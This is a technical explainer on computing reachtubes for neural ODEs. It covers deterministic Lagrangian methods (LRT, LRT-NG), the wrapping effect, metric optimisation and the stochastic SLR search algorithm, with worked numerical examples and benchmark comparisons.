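# Statistical reachtubes for neural ODEs: Lagrangian reachability, SLR and GoTube

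## What a reachtube is and what has to be computed

A reachtube is a region that encloses every state a system of differential equations can pass through over a time interval, from a given set of starting states. Engineers compute reachtubes to check safety. If the tube contains no unsafe states, such as those in which a pole has tipped over, no trajectory from the starting set reaches one. Researchers have built such enclosures for ordinary differential equations for more than fifty years, and more recently some have turned to equations whose right-hand side is a neural network.

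A neural ODE, or continuous-depth model, is a differential equation dx/dt = f(x) in which f is a trained neural network. Chen and colleagues introduced neural ODEs in 2018. An ordinary deep network passes its hidden state through a fixed stack of layers. In a neural ODE, f instead gives the state's rate of change, and a numerical solver integrates the equation forward from the starting state. Neural ODEs can work as controllers, and a common benchmark uses one to balance a pole on a moving cart.

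The flow χ(t, x) is the state at time t of the trajectory that starts at x. The starting states form the initial ball, which has centre x0 and radius δ0. The radius is the size of the disturbance or measurement error that a user wants to cover. A reachset at time t is any set that contains χ(t, x) for every x in the initial ball, so it may be larger than the exact set of reachable states. A reachtube is a sequence of reachsets up to a time horizon T.

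Definitions of a reachtube differ on whether its sets must cover the states reached between the listed times. *Lagrangian Reachability* (Cyranka, Islam and colleagues, 2017) requires each set to cover every state reachable since the previous time stamp, although its experiments compute the tube at discrete times. *On the Verification of Neural ODEs with Stochastic Guarantees* (Gruenbacher, Hasani and colleagues, 2020) requires coverage only at the time stamps. Under this weaker definition, a trajectory could enter an unsafe region between two time stamps and still be inside the reachset at every stamp. The choice of definition depends on the application, as *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2022) notes. The final state is enough for classification, but a controller must keep the system safe throughout.

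Those first two papers introduced LRT and SLR. The same circle of researchers also produced LRT-NG, a successor to LRT, and GoTube, a successor to SLR. LRT and LRT-NG compute a deterministic overapproximation, which is an enclosure proven to contain every reachable state. SLR and GoTube integrate a random sample of trajectories and attach a confidence level to the result.

### Why simulation leaves gaps, and why boxes grow

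Nonlinear differential equations generally have no closed-form solution. A solver can approximate χ(t, x) for any one starting state, but the initial ball contains infinitely many. Gruenbacher, Lechner and colleagues point out in *GoTube* that the computed traces do not show what happens between them. Ten thousand simulated trajectories could all stay near the centre while those starting in a narrow region between two of them move far away. Ruling that out requires knowing how fast the flow can vary with the starting state.

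The traditional alternative is to propagate whole sets. Software encloses the starting states in a box, uses interval arithmetic to compute a box that contains all their successors a short time later, and repeats. This is sound, but the boxes can grow much larger than the sets they enclose, a problem called the wrapping effect.

Zhang and Yap (2026), in *Covers for Initial Value Problem*, work through Moore's classic example. The trajectories of the system x′ = y, y′ = −x circle the origin, and the initial set is a square of side 0.1. The exact set of states rotates without changing size. If the software can store only boxes with sides parallel to the axes, then after a turn through an angle θ it has to replace the tilted square with the smallest upright box around it, which is wider by the factor |cos θ| + |sin θ|. For 45 degrees that factor is √2. After eight such turns, which make one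 revolution, the true square is back where it began, but the box has grown to a width of 0.1 × (√2)⁸ = 1.6, sixteen times too wide.

Shorter steps make this worse. Each step adds less, but there are more of them, and the growth factor over one revolution approaches e^(2π), about 535, as the step size goes to zero. Lohner's method reduces the growth by storing the box in coordinates that turn with the flow. In Zhang and Yap's experiment, which covers the rotating square with many small boxes, the version with Lohner-type propagation needed 85 boxes at every snapshot of the revolution.

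The wrapping effect can also make computed bounds grow rapidly when the system itself is settling down. *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (Revol, 2022) gives the example of a digital filter that computes each new value as 1.8 times the last one, minus 0.9 times the one before, plus an input. When simulated with slightly random inputs, the filter stabilises around 14. In interval arithmetic, the width starts at 0.1, passes 117 by the tenth step and reaches about 10³³ by the hundredth. The filter converges because the positive and negative terms partly cancel, but interval widths always add, so they grow as if both coefficients were positive.

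### The radius as a maximisation problem

The Lagrangian methods organise the work differently. At each time t they take the central trajectory χ(t, x0), put a ball around it, and ask how large the ball has to be. The radius δ must satisfy

δ ≥ m\* = max over x in the initial ball of ‖χ(t, x) − χ(t, x0)‖.

The number m\* is the true maximum. The later algorithms are designed to find a number that is at least m\* and not much larger.

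This problem refers back to the original ball at every time step, so an overestimate at one time need not affect the next. (The deterministic methods are still subject to the wrapping effect when they propagate sensitivities in interval arithmetic.) However, the distance can have many local maxima over the initial ball, and a local search from one starting point may stop at the wrong one. Simulation also errs in the unsafe direction. Numerical error aside, the largest distance in any sample, the sample maximum m̄, never exceeds m\* and nearly always falls below it, which makes a tube of radius m̄ too thin.

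Even with the exact value of m\*, the ball can include unreachable points, because the reachable set need not be round. Zhang and Yap give an example from Eijgenraam in which the flow bends a line segment into a parabolic arc. With their parameters, the arc is 2 wide and 1 high, and any convex set that encloses it also contains a point 0.618 away from it, measured by the larger of the two coordinate differences. Balls and the ellipsoids that some of these methods use instead are all convex, so more computation cannot remove this kind of excess from a single ball or ellipsoid.

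### Why the search can stay on the surface

The maximum always lies on the surface of the initial ball, so the search can ignore the interior. This result relies on two assumptions about f. First, f must be at least locally Lipschitz, which means that within any bounded region the difference between f(x) and f(y) is at most a fixed multiple of the distance between x and y. The multiple may grow with the region. Second, the system must be forward-complete, which means that every trajectory exists for all later times. If a single multiple works for all states, forward-completeness follows. Otherwise it has to be assumed separately. For example, x² is locally Lipschitz, but under dx/dt = x² the trajectory from x = 1 goes to infinity at time 1.

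Under these assumptions, exactly one trajectory passes through each state at each time, so trajectories that start apart never meet. The map from x to χ(t, x) is therefore one-to-one, and it is also continuous. By Brouwer's invariance of domain theorem, a continuous one-to-one map from an open subset of n-dimensional space into the same space has an open image. So the map sends each interior point of the initial ball to an interior point of the reachable set. Some reachable state near that image point is farther from the central trajectory, so no interior point of the ball can be the maximiser.

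Gruenbacher and colleagues note in the SLR paper that the flow is a homeomorphism (a continuous map with a continuous inverse), so it maps the boundary of the starting set to the boundary of its image. Zhang and Yap prove the corresponding theorem for boxes and use it to compute enclosures from only the faces of the starting box. Searching only the boundary reduces the search space from n dimensions to n − 1, so SLR and GoTube sample from the sphere.

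The argument above does not cover the equation in the SLR paper, which writes the right-hand side as f(x, x(0), t, θ), where θ denotes the network's weights. In this form, the derivative can depend on the starting state at every time. For example, if dx/dt = g(x(0)), the state at time 1 is x(0) + g(x(0)), and a suitable g can send an interior point farther out than any point on the surface. The argument does hold for the GoTube paper, which uses dx/dt = f(x).

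### The sensitivity matrix and the stretching factor

Reasoning about the starting states between samples requires the derivative of the flow with respect to the starting state. This derivative is the n × n sensitivity matrix F(t, x) = ∂χ(t, x)/∂x. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th coordinate at time t changes with the j-th starting coordinate.

F obeys a differential equation of its own. Start from the fact that the flow solves the system, ∂χ/∂t = f(χ). Differentiate F in time, swap the order of the two derivatives, and apply the chain rule:

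dF/dt = ∂/∂t (∂χ/∂x) = ∂/∂x (∂χ/∂t) = ∂/∂x f(χ(t, x)) = (∂f/∂x) F.

Here ∂f/∂x is the Jacobian of the network, evaluated at the current state χ(t, x). At time 0, χ(0, x) = x, so F(0) = I, the identity matrix. The equation for F is called the variational equation. A solver integrates it alongside the trajectory, which adds n² scalar equations. It also requires f to be smoother than the surface argument does. In *Lagrangian Reachtubes*, the LRT-NG paper, Gruenbacher, Cyranka and colleagues (2020) assume that f is at least twice differentiable. This suits networks with tanh units better than networks with ReLU units, because ReLU is not differentiable at zero.

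The stretching factor λ at x is the norm of F(t, x) (its largest singular value), or equivalently the square root of the largest eigenvalue of FᵀF. It is the most that the flow magnifies any tiny displacement of x. The terms come from continuum mechanics, which studies how bodies deform. Here the body is the initial ball, F is the deformation gradient, and FᵀF is the Cauchy–Green deformation tensor. The LRT-NG paper uses "stretching factor" for an upper bound over the whole ball, while the GoTube paper uses it for the value at a single point.

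For two starting states a finite distance apart, the mean value inequality gives

‖χ(t, x) − χ(t, y)‖ ≤ (max of λ along the segment from x to y) × ‖x − y‖.

The largest stretching factor over a convex region is thus a Lipschitz constant of the flow on that region. It bounds how far apart two outcomes can be per unit of initial separation. It differs from the Lipschitz constant of f, the right-hand side of the equation.

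With y at the centre, the inequality shows that m\* is at most Λδ0, where Λ bounds the stretching factor over the entire initial ball. Deterministic tubes are based on this bound. With x at a sampled point, the inequality bounds the final position of an unsampled neighbour at distance r from the sample. The neighbour's distance from the central trajectory exceeds the sample's by at most r times the local Lipschitz constant. SLR and GoTube build on this second bound.

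### A linear example

A small system makes all of these quantities visible. Let

x1′ = 0.5·x1, x2′ = −x2,

with centre 0, initial radius δ0 = 0.1 and target time t = 1. The first coordinate grows and the second decays. The central trajectory stays at 0, and the Jacobian is the constant matrix diag(0.5, −1), so the variational equation has the solution F(t) = diag(e^(0.5t), e^(−t)). At t = 1,

F = diag(1.649, 0.368),

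the same for every starting state. The stretching factor is 1.649.

The initial disc becomes an ellipse with half-axes 0.1649 and 0.0368. The true maximum is m\* = 0.1649, attained by the trajectories from (0.1, 0) and (−0.1, 0). Both points are on the surface of the initial disc, consistent with the argument. The deterministic bound Λδ0 is also 1.649 × 0.1 = 0.1649, but this exact match is special to linear systems. When f is nonlinear, F varies with the starting state, and a bound that assumes the worst stretching everywhere will usually be too large. The round reachset is also loose, because a disc of radius 0.1649 has about 4.5 times the area of the ellipse.

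Suppose we simulate only the four diagonal points of the circle, at 45, 135, 225 and 315 degrees. All four end at distance 0.1194 from the centre. Reporting that distance as the radius would make it 28 percent too small, and we could not detect the error from the four results because they are identical. The Lipschitz constant gives a safe but loose bound. Every point of the circle lies within 0.0765 of a sample, so no trajectory can end farther from the centre than 0.1194 + 1.649 × 0.0765 ≈ 0.246. With 360 evenly spaced samples that include (0.1, 0), the same calculation gives about 0.166.

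### What is random and what is not

The system in this example is deterministic, as is every system that SLR and GoTube are meant for. The same starting state always yields the same trajectory, and m\* is a fixed number, even if unknown. "Stochastic" describes the algorithm, which draws its starting points at random. Two runs on the same network can therefore return different radii, and the error probability γ refers to the chance that a run returns a radius below m\*.

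The phrase has a different meaning elsewhere in control theory. Gleason, Vinod and Oishi (2018), in *Lagrangian Approximations for Stochastic Reachability of a Target Tube*, study systems in which a random disturbance enters at every step, so one starting state has many possible futures. They look for the starting states from which some controller keeps the system inside a prescribed tube with at least a given probability. They also use "Lagrangian" differently, to mean computing with operations on sets, such as intersections and sums.

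The two senses do get mixed up. *TubeDAgger* (2025), which uses GoTube to bound the states that a learned expert policy visits, describes stochastic reach-tube methods as incorporating probabilistic models of noise, and GoTube as propagating probability distributions over inputs. But a GoTube user supplies a ball of starting states without a probability distribution over it. GoTube samples uniformly from the ball's surface to search for the worst case, which assumes nothing about which starting states are likely in practice. Gruenbacher and colleagues list neural stochastic differential equations, where noise acts on the state as it evolves, among the systems that GoTube cannot yet verify.

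## Building a deterministic tube from stretching factors

The deterministic Lagrangian tools set the radius of each reachset to Λδ0 and use interval arithmetic to guarantee that Λ bounds the stretching factor over the whole initial ball. An overestimate of Λ is still safe, so the hard part is keeping Λ small.

### The procedure

The original algorithm, which Cyranka and colleagues set out in 2017, has four essential steps at each time stamp:

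1. Integrate the central trajectory with validated arithmetic. The integrator rounds outwards and adds a bound on its own truncation error, so it returns a box that certainly contains χ(t, x0).
2. Put a box around the current reachset and integrate the variational equation over all the states in it. The result is an interval matrix [F], a matrix whose entries are intervals, which contains F(t, x) for every x in the initial ball.
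3. Choose a metric and find a number Λ that is at least the norm of every matrix in [F].
4. Multiply Λ by δ0.

In LRT, the δ0 of the last step is the radius at the previous time stamp, so the stretching factors multiply and any overestimate in one carries over to all later reachsets. LRT-NG instead computes [F] relative to time 0 and always multiplies the original δ0 by the resulting stretching factor.

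Most of the computation goes into the second step, which Gruenbacher, Cyranka and colleagues (2019), in *Under the Hood of a Stand-Alone Lagrangian Reachability Tool*, describe in detail. Let [X] be the box around the current reachset and h the time step. The software first looks for a larger box [Y] such that

[X] + [0, h] · f([Y]) ⊆ [Y].

No trajectory that starts in [X] can leave [Y] during the step. The software then evaluates the Jacobian of f over these boxes and gets an interval matrix [J] that encloses the sensitivity over this one step. By the chain rule, the new [F] is the product of [J] and the old [F].

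To limit wrapping in these repeated products, the tool stores [F] as an ordinary matrix plus an interval deviation, and at each step it picks a new rotated basis for the deviation. This is Lohner's method again, applied to sensitivities instead of states.

### Why the radius is large enough

Take any x in the initial ball and follow the straight segment from x0 to x, which consists of the points x0 + s(x − x0) for s between 0 and 1. A ball is convex, so the whole segment lies inside it. By the chain rule, the derivative of χ(t, x0 + s(x − x0)) with respect to s is F(t, x0 + s(x − x0)) (x − x0). Integrating from 0 to 1 gives

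χ(t, x) − χ(t, x0) = ∫₀¹ F(t, x0 + s(x − x0)) (x − x0) ds.

Every F in this integral belongs to [F], so its norm is at most Λ. Since the norm of an integral is at most the integral of the norm, the right-hand side has norm at most Λ‖x − x0‖ ≤ Λδ0. This holds for every x in the ball, so the tube is conservative.

At this step, the 2017 proof by Cyranka and colleagues wrongly assumes that some state ξ on the segment always satisfies χ(t, x) − χ(t, x0) = F(t, ξ)(x − x0). Such a ξ exists for functions with one output, but may not exist for functions with several. Suppose a flow bends a segment of length π into half of a unit circle without stretching it. Then F(t, ξ)(x − x0) has length π for every ξ, but χ(t, x) − χ(t, x0) has length 2. Using the integral version instead fixes the proof without changing the bound.

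The equation dx/dt = x² shows how the bound behaves when F varies. Its flow is χ(t, x) = x/(1 − tx), so F = 1/(1 − tx)². Suppose the starting states range from 0.4 to 0.6, with centre 0.5, and t = 1. The centre moves to 1 and the state 0.6 moves to 1.5, so the true maximum distance from the centre is 0.5. The stretching factor is 4 at the centre and 6.25 at 0.6. The centre's value would give a radius of 0.4, which is too small, while the largest value gives 0.625, which is safe but 25 percent too large, even though this calculation contains no interval error.

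### Choosing the metric

Write a positive definite matrix as M = AᵀA. In the metric M, the distance between x and y is ‖A(x − y)‖, and a ball of radius δ around a centre c is the ellipsoid of points with ‖A(x − c)‖ ≤ δ. If the initial ball uses the matrix A0 and the reachset uses A, the proof above goes through with the requirement

Λ ≥ ‖A F A0⁻¹‖ for every F in [F].

Any invertible A gives a valid tube, so the choice affects only tightness, but the effect is large. Cyranka and colleagues ran a version of LRT that kept the Euclidean metric throughout. On a forced Van der Pol oscillator, its final volume was 5.6 × 10⁷ times the initial volume, compared with 1.2 × 10⁻⁴² times with adapted metrics. The Euclidean version blew up on the Brusselator (a model of a chemical reaction) and on a robot arm.

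LRT computed its metric by taking one matrix F from the interval matrix and minimising ‖A F A⁻¹‖, with the same A on both sides. This is reasonable if the metric stays fixed for many steps, because the radius is then multiplied by this norm at each step. LRT used explicit formulas in two dimensions, but in higher dimensions it used a slow semidefinite optimiser, which searches over positive definite matrices.

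Cyranka, Islam and colleagues (2018) found a formula for the same minimum in *Tight Continuous-Time Reachtubes for Lagrangian Reachability*. They set A = V⁻¹, where the columns of V are the eigenvectors of F. The matrices F and AFA⁻¹ have the same eigenvalues, and the norm of a matrix is never less than the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. If F has a full set of eigenvectors, AFA⁻¹ is diagonal and its norm equals that lower limit. (If the eigenvalues are complex, the real version has 2 × 2 blocks instead.) For their example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (−4, 1), the formula reduces the stretching factor from 4.19, the Euclidean norm, to 2.24.

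But a small stretching factor does not guarantee a small set, because the ellipsoid's size depends on the metric as well as on the radius measured in it. In the linear example of the previous section, F = diag(1.649, 0.368) and the eigenvectors are the coordinate axes, so the 2018 formula gives A = I and a round reachset of area 0.0854. Every other diagonal A gives the same factor of 1.649, so minimizing the factor does not favor a much thinner ellipse over the disc. Changing the metric could also enlarge the tube, as Cyranka and colleagues had already noticed in 2017 when LRT switched coordinates on the forced Van der Pol oscillator.

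In the LRT-NG paper, Gruenbacher and colleagues call the earlier formula "a correct result for the wrong optimization problem". They minimise the volume of the ellipsoid instead, and the answer is even simpler:

A = A0 F⁻¹,

where F is the sensitivity matrix at the centre.

The proof needs two facts. First, an ellipsoid with matrix A and radius r has volume c·rⁿ/|det A|, where c is the volume of the unit ball in n dimensions. Second, the absolute value of a determinant is the product of the singular values, so it is at most the largest singular value to the power n. Apply the second fact to the matrix A F A0⁻¹, whose largest singular value is Λ:

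Λⁿ ≥ |det A| · |det F| / |det A0|.

Substitute this into the volume of the reachset, which has radius Λδ0:

volume = c·(Λδ0)ⁿ / |det A| ≥ c·δ0ⁿ · |det F| / |det A0|.

The right-hand side no longer contains A, so it is a lower bound on the volume for every choice of metric. The choice A = A0F⁻¹ attains this bound, because A F A0⁻¹ is then the identity, Λ = 1 and the volume is c·δ0ⁿ/|det A|. This equals the initial volume times |det F|, which is the volume of the initial ball after the linearised flow has deformed it.

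In the linear example, A0 is the identity and A = diag(0.607, 2.718). The radius stays at 0.1, and the reachset is exactly the ellipse of reachable states, with an area of 0.0191.

The theorem covers only one matrix, the sensitivity at the centre. For a nonlinear system, [F] contains other matrices, Λ exceeds 1, and A0F⁻¹ need not be the best choice for the whole set. In *Parametric Reachable Sets Via Controlled Dynamical Embeddings*, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2025) let the matrix A evolve continuously by a differential equation whose solution is A0F⁻¹. They enlarge the radius at a rate that covers the difference between the Jacobian at the centre and the Jacobian elsewhere. Computing that rate requires solving a semidefinite program at every step, and the method took 18.6 seconds on a four-dimensional robot arm with a horizon of 10.

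In a second paper, *Efficient Norm-Based Reachable Sets via Iterative Dynamic Programming*, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2025) prove that this shape with an unchanged radius is exact for every linear system, including time-varying ones. For nonlinear systems they optimise the whole path of A over time, and find that allowing a larger set early on can lead to a smaller one at the end. So A0F⁻¹ looks like a good default for neural ODEs, but probably not the best available.

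### Intersecting two reachsets

LRT-NG computes two reachsets at each time, an ellipsoid in the optimal metric and a ball in the Euclidean metric. Because the bound holds in both metrics, every reachable state lies in both sets, so the tool keeps their intersection.

With an exact F, the ellipsoid lies inside the ball, but interval error can push part of it outside. In the linear example, if interval arithmetic determines each entry of F only to within 0.1, the Euclidean stretching factor rises from 1.649 to 1.757 and the disc's radius becomes 0.176. In the optimal metric, multiplying by F⁻¹ magnifies the errors along the contracting direction, and Λ rises from 1 to 1.368. The ellipse now has half-axes of 0.226 and 0.050, so it is thinner than the disc but sticks out at both ends. A box around the intersection has half-widths of 0.176, from the disc, and 0.050, from the ellipse.

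A smaller box at the current time stamp also gives a narrower [F] later, because the next step integrates the variational equation over a box around the reachset.

### Restarting the centre

LRT represented the centre as a box and integrated each box to get the next. The boxes grew through wrapping, even though the true centre is a single point. At each step, LRT-NG continues from the midpoint of the box and moves the uncertainty into the radius.

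Let σ be a bound on the distance between the true central trajectory and the point that LRT-NG is using. Over one step, the flow magnifies the existing error by at most the one-step stretching factor Λ′ near the centre. The integrator then adds a new error of at most ε, the radius of its box in the current metric. Hence

new σ = Λ′ · old σ + ε.

By the triangle inequality, the reachset centred on the midpoint contains all reachable states if its radius is Λδ0 + σ.

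The optimal metric also helps here because the one-step sensitivity at the centre is the identity in that metric. When σ is small, Λ′ is therefore only slightly above 1, and the errors accumulate almost additively.

### Covering the times between steps

All of this bounds the states at the time stamps. LRT also gets boxes for the times in between from its integrator, but they are coarse. The 2018 method computes tighter bounds by enlarging each ball until no trajectory can leave it before the next time stamp. Suppose the ball at the start of a step of length h has radius δ. A radius Δ is large enough for the whole step if

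δ + h · (the largest value of ‖f‖ in the ball of radius Δ) ≤ Δ.

To leave the larger ball, a trajectory would have to cross the gap between δ and Δ. It is still inside the larger ball while crossing, so the speed limit applies and it cannot finish within time h.

The condition has Δ on both sides, so the algorithm guesses and checks. The first guess comes from a convex optimiser, which is fast but may miss the true maximum because ‖f‖ usually has several peaks. The algorithm then uses dReal, a solver for formulas over the real numbers, to check whether any state in the ball exceeds the assumed speed. If dReal proves that none does, the radius is valid. Otherwise the algorithm raises the guess and checks again. A bad first guess slows the algorithm but cannot make the tube unsound.

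The enlarged ball stays where the centre was at the start of the step, so it must also cover the centre's movement. If the ball has radius 10⁻⁴ and the centre moves at speed 1, a step of 0.01 requires a radius of at least 0.0101, about a hundred times larger. Small initial balls therefore need very short steps.

Cyranka and colleagues compared this method with CAPD, an established C++ library for validated integration, on seven systems. The method produced smaller tubes on five of them. On the Dubins car, a simple model of a steered vehicle, its tube had a total volume of 0.24, against 2.8 for CAPD. On a seven-dimensional biological model, its tube's volume was about 10,000 times that of CAPD's. The LRT-NG theorem, by contrast, covers only the time stamps, so a safety proof for a controller needs an added step to cover the times between them.

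### Results on nine systems

Gruenbacher and colleagues tested LRT-NG on nine systems with 2 to 17 dimensions. They compared it with CAPD, the older LRT, and Flow\*, which encloses the solution in a polynomial plus an interval remainder. All tools ran on the same laptop, with integration orders of 1, 2 or 4. The table gives the smallest average reachset volume that each tool reached at any order. "Blew up" means the volume exploded before the horizon.

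| System (dimensions) | Horizon | Initial radius | LRT-NG | Flow\* | CAPD | LRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brusselator (2) | 9 | 0.01 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Van der Pol oscillator (2) | 40 | 0.01 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.5 × 10⁻³ | 3.7 × 10⁻³ |
| Cardiac cell (2) | 10 | 10⁻⁴ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Dubins car (3) | 15 | 0.01 | 0.131 | 0.045 | 0.118 | 385 |
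| Robot arm (4) | 40 | 0.005 | 7.9 × 10⁻¹¹ | 8.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ | blew up |
| Cartpole, linear controller (4) | 10 | 10⁻⁴ | 7.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 7 × 10⁻¹³ | 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ | blew up |
| Quadcopter (17) | 2 | 0.005 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁵⁶ | 9.7 × 10⁻²⁵ | 1.7 × 10⁻³¹ | blew up |
| Cartpole, neural ODE (12) | 1 | 10⁻⁴ | 3.9 × 10⁻²⁷ | blew up | blew up | blew up |
| Cartpole, LTC network (12) | 0.35 | 10⁻⁴ | 4.5 × 10⁻³³ | blew up | blew up | blew up |

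LRT-NG has the smallest tube on six of the nine systems, and its tube is smaller than the old LRT's on all nine. Flow\* has the smallest tube on the Brusselator, the Van der Pol oscillator and the Dubins car, in each case with order 4, possibly because its polynomials can follow a reachable set that bends and an ellipsoid cannot. On the Dubins car, CAPD's tube is also smaller than LRT-NG's, by about a tenth.

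Volume multiplies the widths in all dimensions, so it exaggerates the gaps in the higher-dimensional rows. On the linearly controlled cartpole, CAPD's volume is 3,600 times that of LRT-NG, which makes the set about 8 times as wide in each of the four dimensions. On the quadcopter, a factor of about 10²⁴ in volume corresponds to about 27 times the width per dimension. These differences in width are still big, and could determine whether a tube touches an unsafe region.

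The rankings also depend on the settings. With an initial radius of 0.001 instead of 10⁻⁴, LRT-NG was the first tool to blow up on the cardiac cell, while Flow\* stayed tight to the end. On the Brusselator, Flow\* had the smallest average volume up to time 9 but blew up before time 10, while CAPD lasted until 19.1 and LRT-NG until 22.6. In the 2017 LRT experiments, however, Flow\* had reached time 20 on a Brusselator with the same initial width, so its failure in 2020 may be due more to the chosen order or starting point than to the tool itself. Gruenbacher and colleagues describe LRT-NG as moderately faster than Flow\* and CAPD as much faster than both.

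The last two rows matter most for neural ODEs. In both, a controller with eight neurons is combined with the four cartpole variables, giving 12 dimensions. In the first controller, each neuron decays at a fixed rate towards a tanh of its inputs. The second is a liquid time-constant (LTC) network, in which the inputs also change how fast each neuron responds. Flow\* and CAPD could not get past 0.135 seconds on the first. On the second, Flow\* blew up before 0.29 seconds and CAPD before 0.33. The table entry for LRT-NG stops at 0.35 seconds, although the paper's text gives 0.57.

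No other tool in the comparison handled either system, so this was progress. But these tubes are very limited as safety guarantees. An initial radius of 10⁻⁴ allows the pole's starting angle to vary by about 0.006 degrees either way, and the guarantee lasts a second or less. The time steps were 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶ seconds, so even these short tubes took 100,000 and 350,000 steps.

### Why the tube still blows up

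The optimal metric and the restarted centre remove two sources of excess. The largest remaining source is the interval matrix [F], because its width depends on the size of the reachset, which in turn depends on [F].

To integrate the variational equation, the tool evaluates the Jacobian over a whole box. For a tanh neuron, the Jacobian contains the slope of tanh at the neuron's total input. If that input ranges from −1 to 1 over the box, the slope ranges from 0.42 to 1. A wider box gives a wider range of slopes, so [F] widens and Λ rises. The next reachset is then larger and needs a larger box.

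A crude model captures this loop. Suppose the flow itself contracts distances at rate a, while the uncertainty in the Jacobian adds growth in proportion to the current radius:

dδ/dt = −aδ + cδ².

The tube shrinks forever if the initial radius is below a/c, and reaches infinite size in finite time if it is above a/c. Without contraction (a = 0), the tube blows up at time 1/(cδ0), so a ball with a tenth of the initial radius lasts ten times longer. This is consistent with the cardiac cell results, where a tenfold change in the initial radius took LRT-NG from being the first method to fail to producing the tightest tube. It may also explain why the neural cartpoles needed such small initial balls.

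The loop gets stronger as the number of dimensions increases. The smallest box around a 12-dimensional ball has about 3,000 times its volume, and its corners are 3.5 radii from the centre. The tool has to allow for the Jacobian at those corners even though no reachable state is there. For tilted ellipsoids, the volume ratio is even larger. In 12 dimensions, [F] has 144 entries that all depend on the same 12 starting coordinates, but interval arithmetic lets each entry vary independently, so [F] includes many matrices that are not the sensitivity at any state.

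Shorter integration steps reduce the truncation error but require more matrix products, each of which can add wrapping. LRT-NG supports integration orders up to 4, and its developers found that higher orders were slower and suffered more from wrapping. But the 2019 stand-alone tool, which used low orders to save time, blew up on several systems that earlier versions had handled.

A tube that has blown up is still a correct enclosure, but it overlaps the unsafe states and so cannot prove safety. Not all deterministic methods have this problem. In the SLR paper, Gruenbacher and colleagues list four deterministic tools without a wrapping effect, which work from simulations, contraction bounds or second-order sensitivities. Their own method, SLR, instead keeps the central trajectory and the metric A0F⁻¹ from LRT-NG but searches for the largest distance directly, rather than bounding it with an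 interval matrix propagated from time 0.

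## Replacing interval propagation with random search: the SLR algorithm

Stochastic Lagrangian Reachability (SLR), which Gruenbacher and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2021, searches the surface of the initial ball for the starting state whose trajectory is farthest from the centre's trajectory at time t. The distance to maximise is d(x) = ‖χ(t, x) − χ(t, x0)‖, though the paper equivalently minimises −d(x). SLR reports a radius of μ·m̄, where μ is the tightness factor and m̄ is the largest distance found so far.

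Since m̄ never exceeds m\*, this radius is at most μ times the true maximum, whatever the samples are. Chance only affects whether the radius is large enough. A user who sets μ = 1.1 and γ = 0.05 asks for a radius that is at most 10 percent too large and has at most a 5 percent chance of being too small.

### The search at one time stamp

At each time t, SLR repeats the following loop:

1. Draw a starting state x at random from the surface of the initial ball and integrate its trajectory to time t.
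2. If x lies outside every existing cap, follow the gradient of d uphill from x until the relative improvement per step falls below a tolerance. Add the point reached to the list of visited points.
3. Set m̄ to the largest distance at any visited point.
4. Draw a cap around each visited point, small enough that no distance inside it can exceed μ·m̄. If m̄ has risen, recompute the existing caps as well.
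5. Estimate the probability that some cap contains the maximiser. Stop once it reaches 1 − γ.

The second step borrows from tabu search, a family of optimisation methods that avoid places they have already tried. SLR can safely skip climbing from a point inside a cap because it already has a bound on every distance in the cap, even though the climb might lead out of the cap to a higher peak.

The first step must sample the sphere so that regions of equal area are equally likely to be chosen. The paper describes points on the sphere by n − 1 angles. Drawing the angle uniformly works on a circle, but in three or more dimensions, drawing every angle uniformly crowds the samples around the poles. An implementation can instead draw n independent normally distributed numbers and rescale the resulting vector to length δ0.

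For the last step, SLR uses only the random samples, because the end points of gradient ascent are not drawn at random. If p_x is the fraction of the sphere's area inside the cap around sample x, the estimate is 1 minus the product of (1 − p_x) over these samples. This formula needs care because the sizes of the caps depend on the samples. The convergence proof avoids this difficulty by using a single radius for all samples.

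Anyone implementing SLR from the paper should also check the return value. The printed pseudocode returns m̄, while the text uses μ·m̄, and only the second has the guarantee. Neubauer (2023), in *Robustness Analysis of Continuous-Depth Neural Networks*, restates the algorithm with μ·m̄. (Neubauer is the first author of the SLR paper, which appeared under the name Gruenbacher.)

### How large a cap can be

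Take a visited point x and any other point y on the sphere. If λ is an upper bound on the stretching factor along the segment from x to y, the mean value inequality gives

d(y) ≤ d(x) + λ‖y − x‖.

The right-hand side stays at or below μ·m̄ as long as y is within distance

r = (μ·m̄ − d(x)) / λ

of x. This is the cap radius. If λ is a guaranteed bound, the statement about the cap is certain, and the only random thing is where the caps land.

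Samples with smaller distances get larger caps, and every cap grows when m̄ rises. SLR uses gradient ascent because finding a new maximum distance raises m̄ and so enlarges the caps around all earlier samples.

In the linear example, with λ = 1.649 and δ0 = 0.1, the four diagonal starting points ended at distance 0.1194, against a true maximum of 0.1649. With μ = 1.1, their caps have radius 0.1 × 0.1194 / 1.649 = 0.0072 and together cover only 9 percent of the circle, so SLR would keep searching. Ascent from any of the four points leads to (0.1, 0) or (−0.1, 0) and raises m̄ to 0.1649. The caps around the original four points then grow to radius 0.0375 and cover 48 percent of the circle.

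The theorem as the paper states it has a small gap. It requires λ to hold over a region that contains the cap, which is a patch of the ball's surface, but the straight segment from x to y passes through the inside of the ball. In practice, interval arithmetic closes this gap because it works with a box around the cap, and a box that contains both ends of a segment contains all of it.

### Finding r and λ together

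The bound λ has to hold throughout the cap, but the size of the cap depends on λ, so SLR computes the two iteratively. It starts with a λ for the whole initial ball, which is valid for any cap but usually too large, and computes a first cap radius r. It then picks a smaller region around x, with a radius s halfway between the old region's radius and r, and computes λ again over that region. A smaller region usually has a smaller λ, which makes r larger. The iteration stops when s is close to r but no smaller, so that the region contains the cap.

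For example, suppose δ0 = 0.1, μ·m̄ − d(x) = 0.02, and the stretching factor within distance s of x is at most 2 + 10s. No two points of the ball are more than 0.2 apart, so the first λ is 4 and the first r is 0.005. The next region has radius 0.0525, which gives λ = 2.525 and r = 0.0079. The cap's radius approaches 0.0095, the solution of r(2 + 10r) = 0.02, which is almost double its first value.

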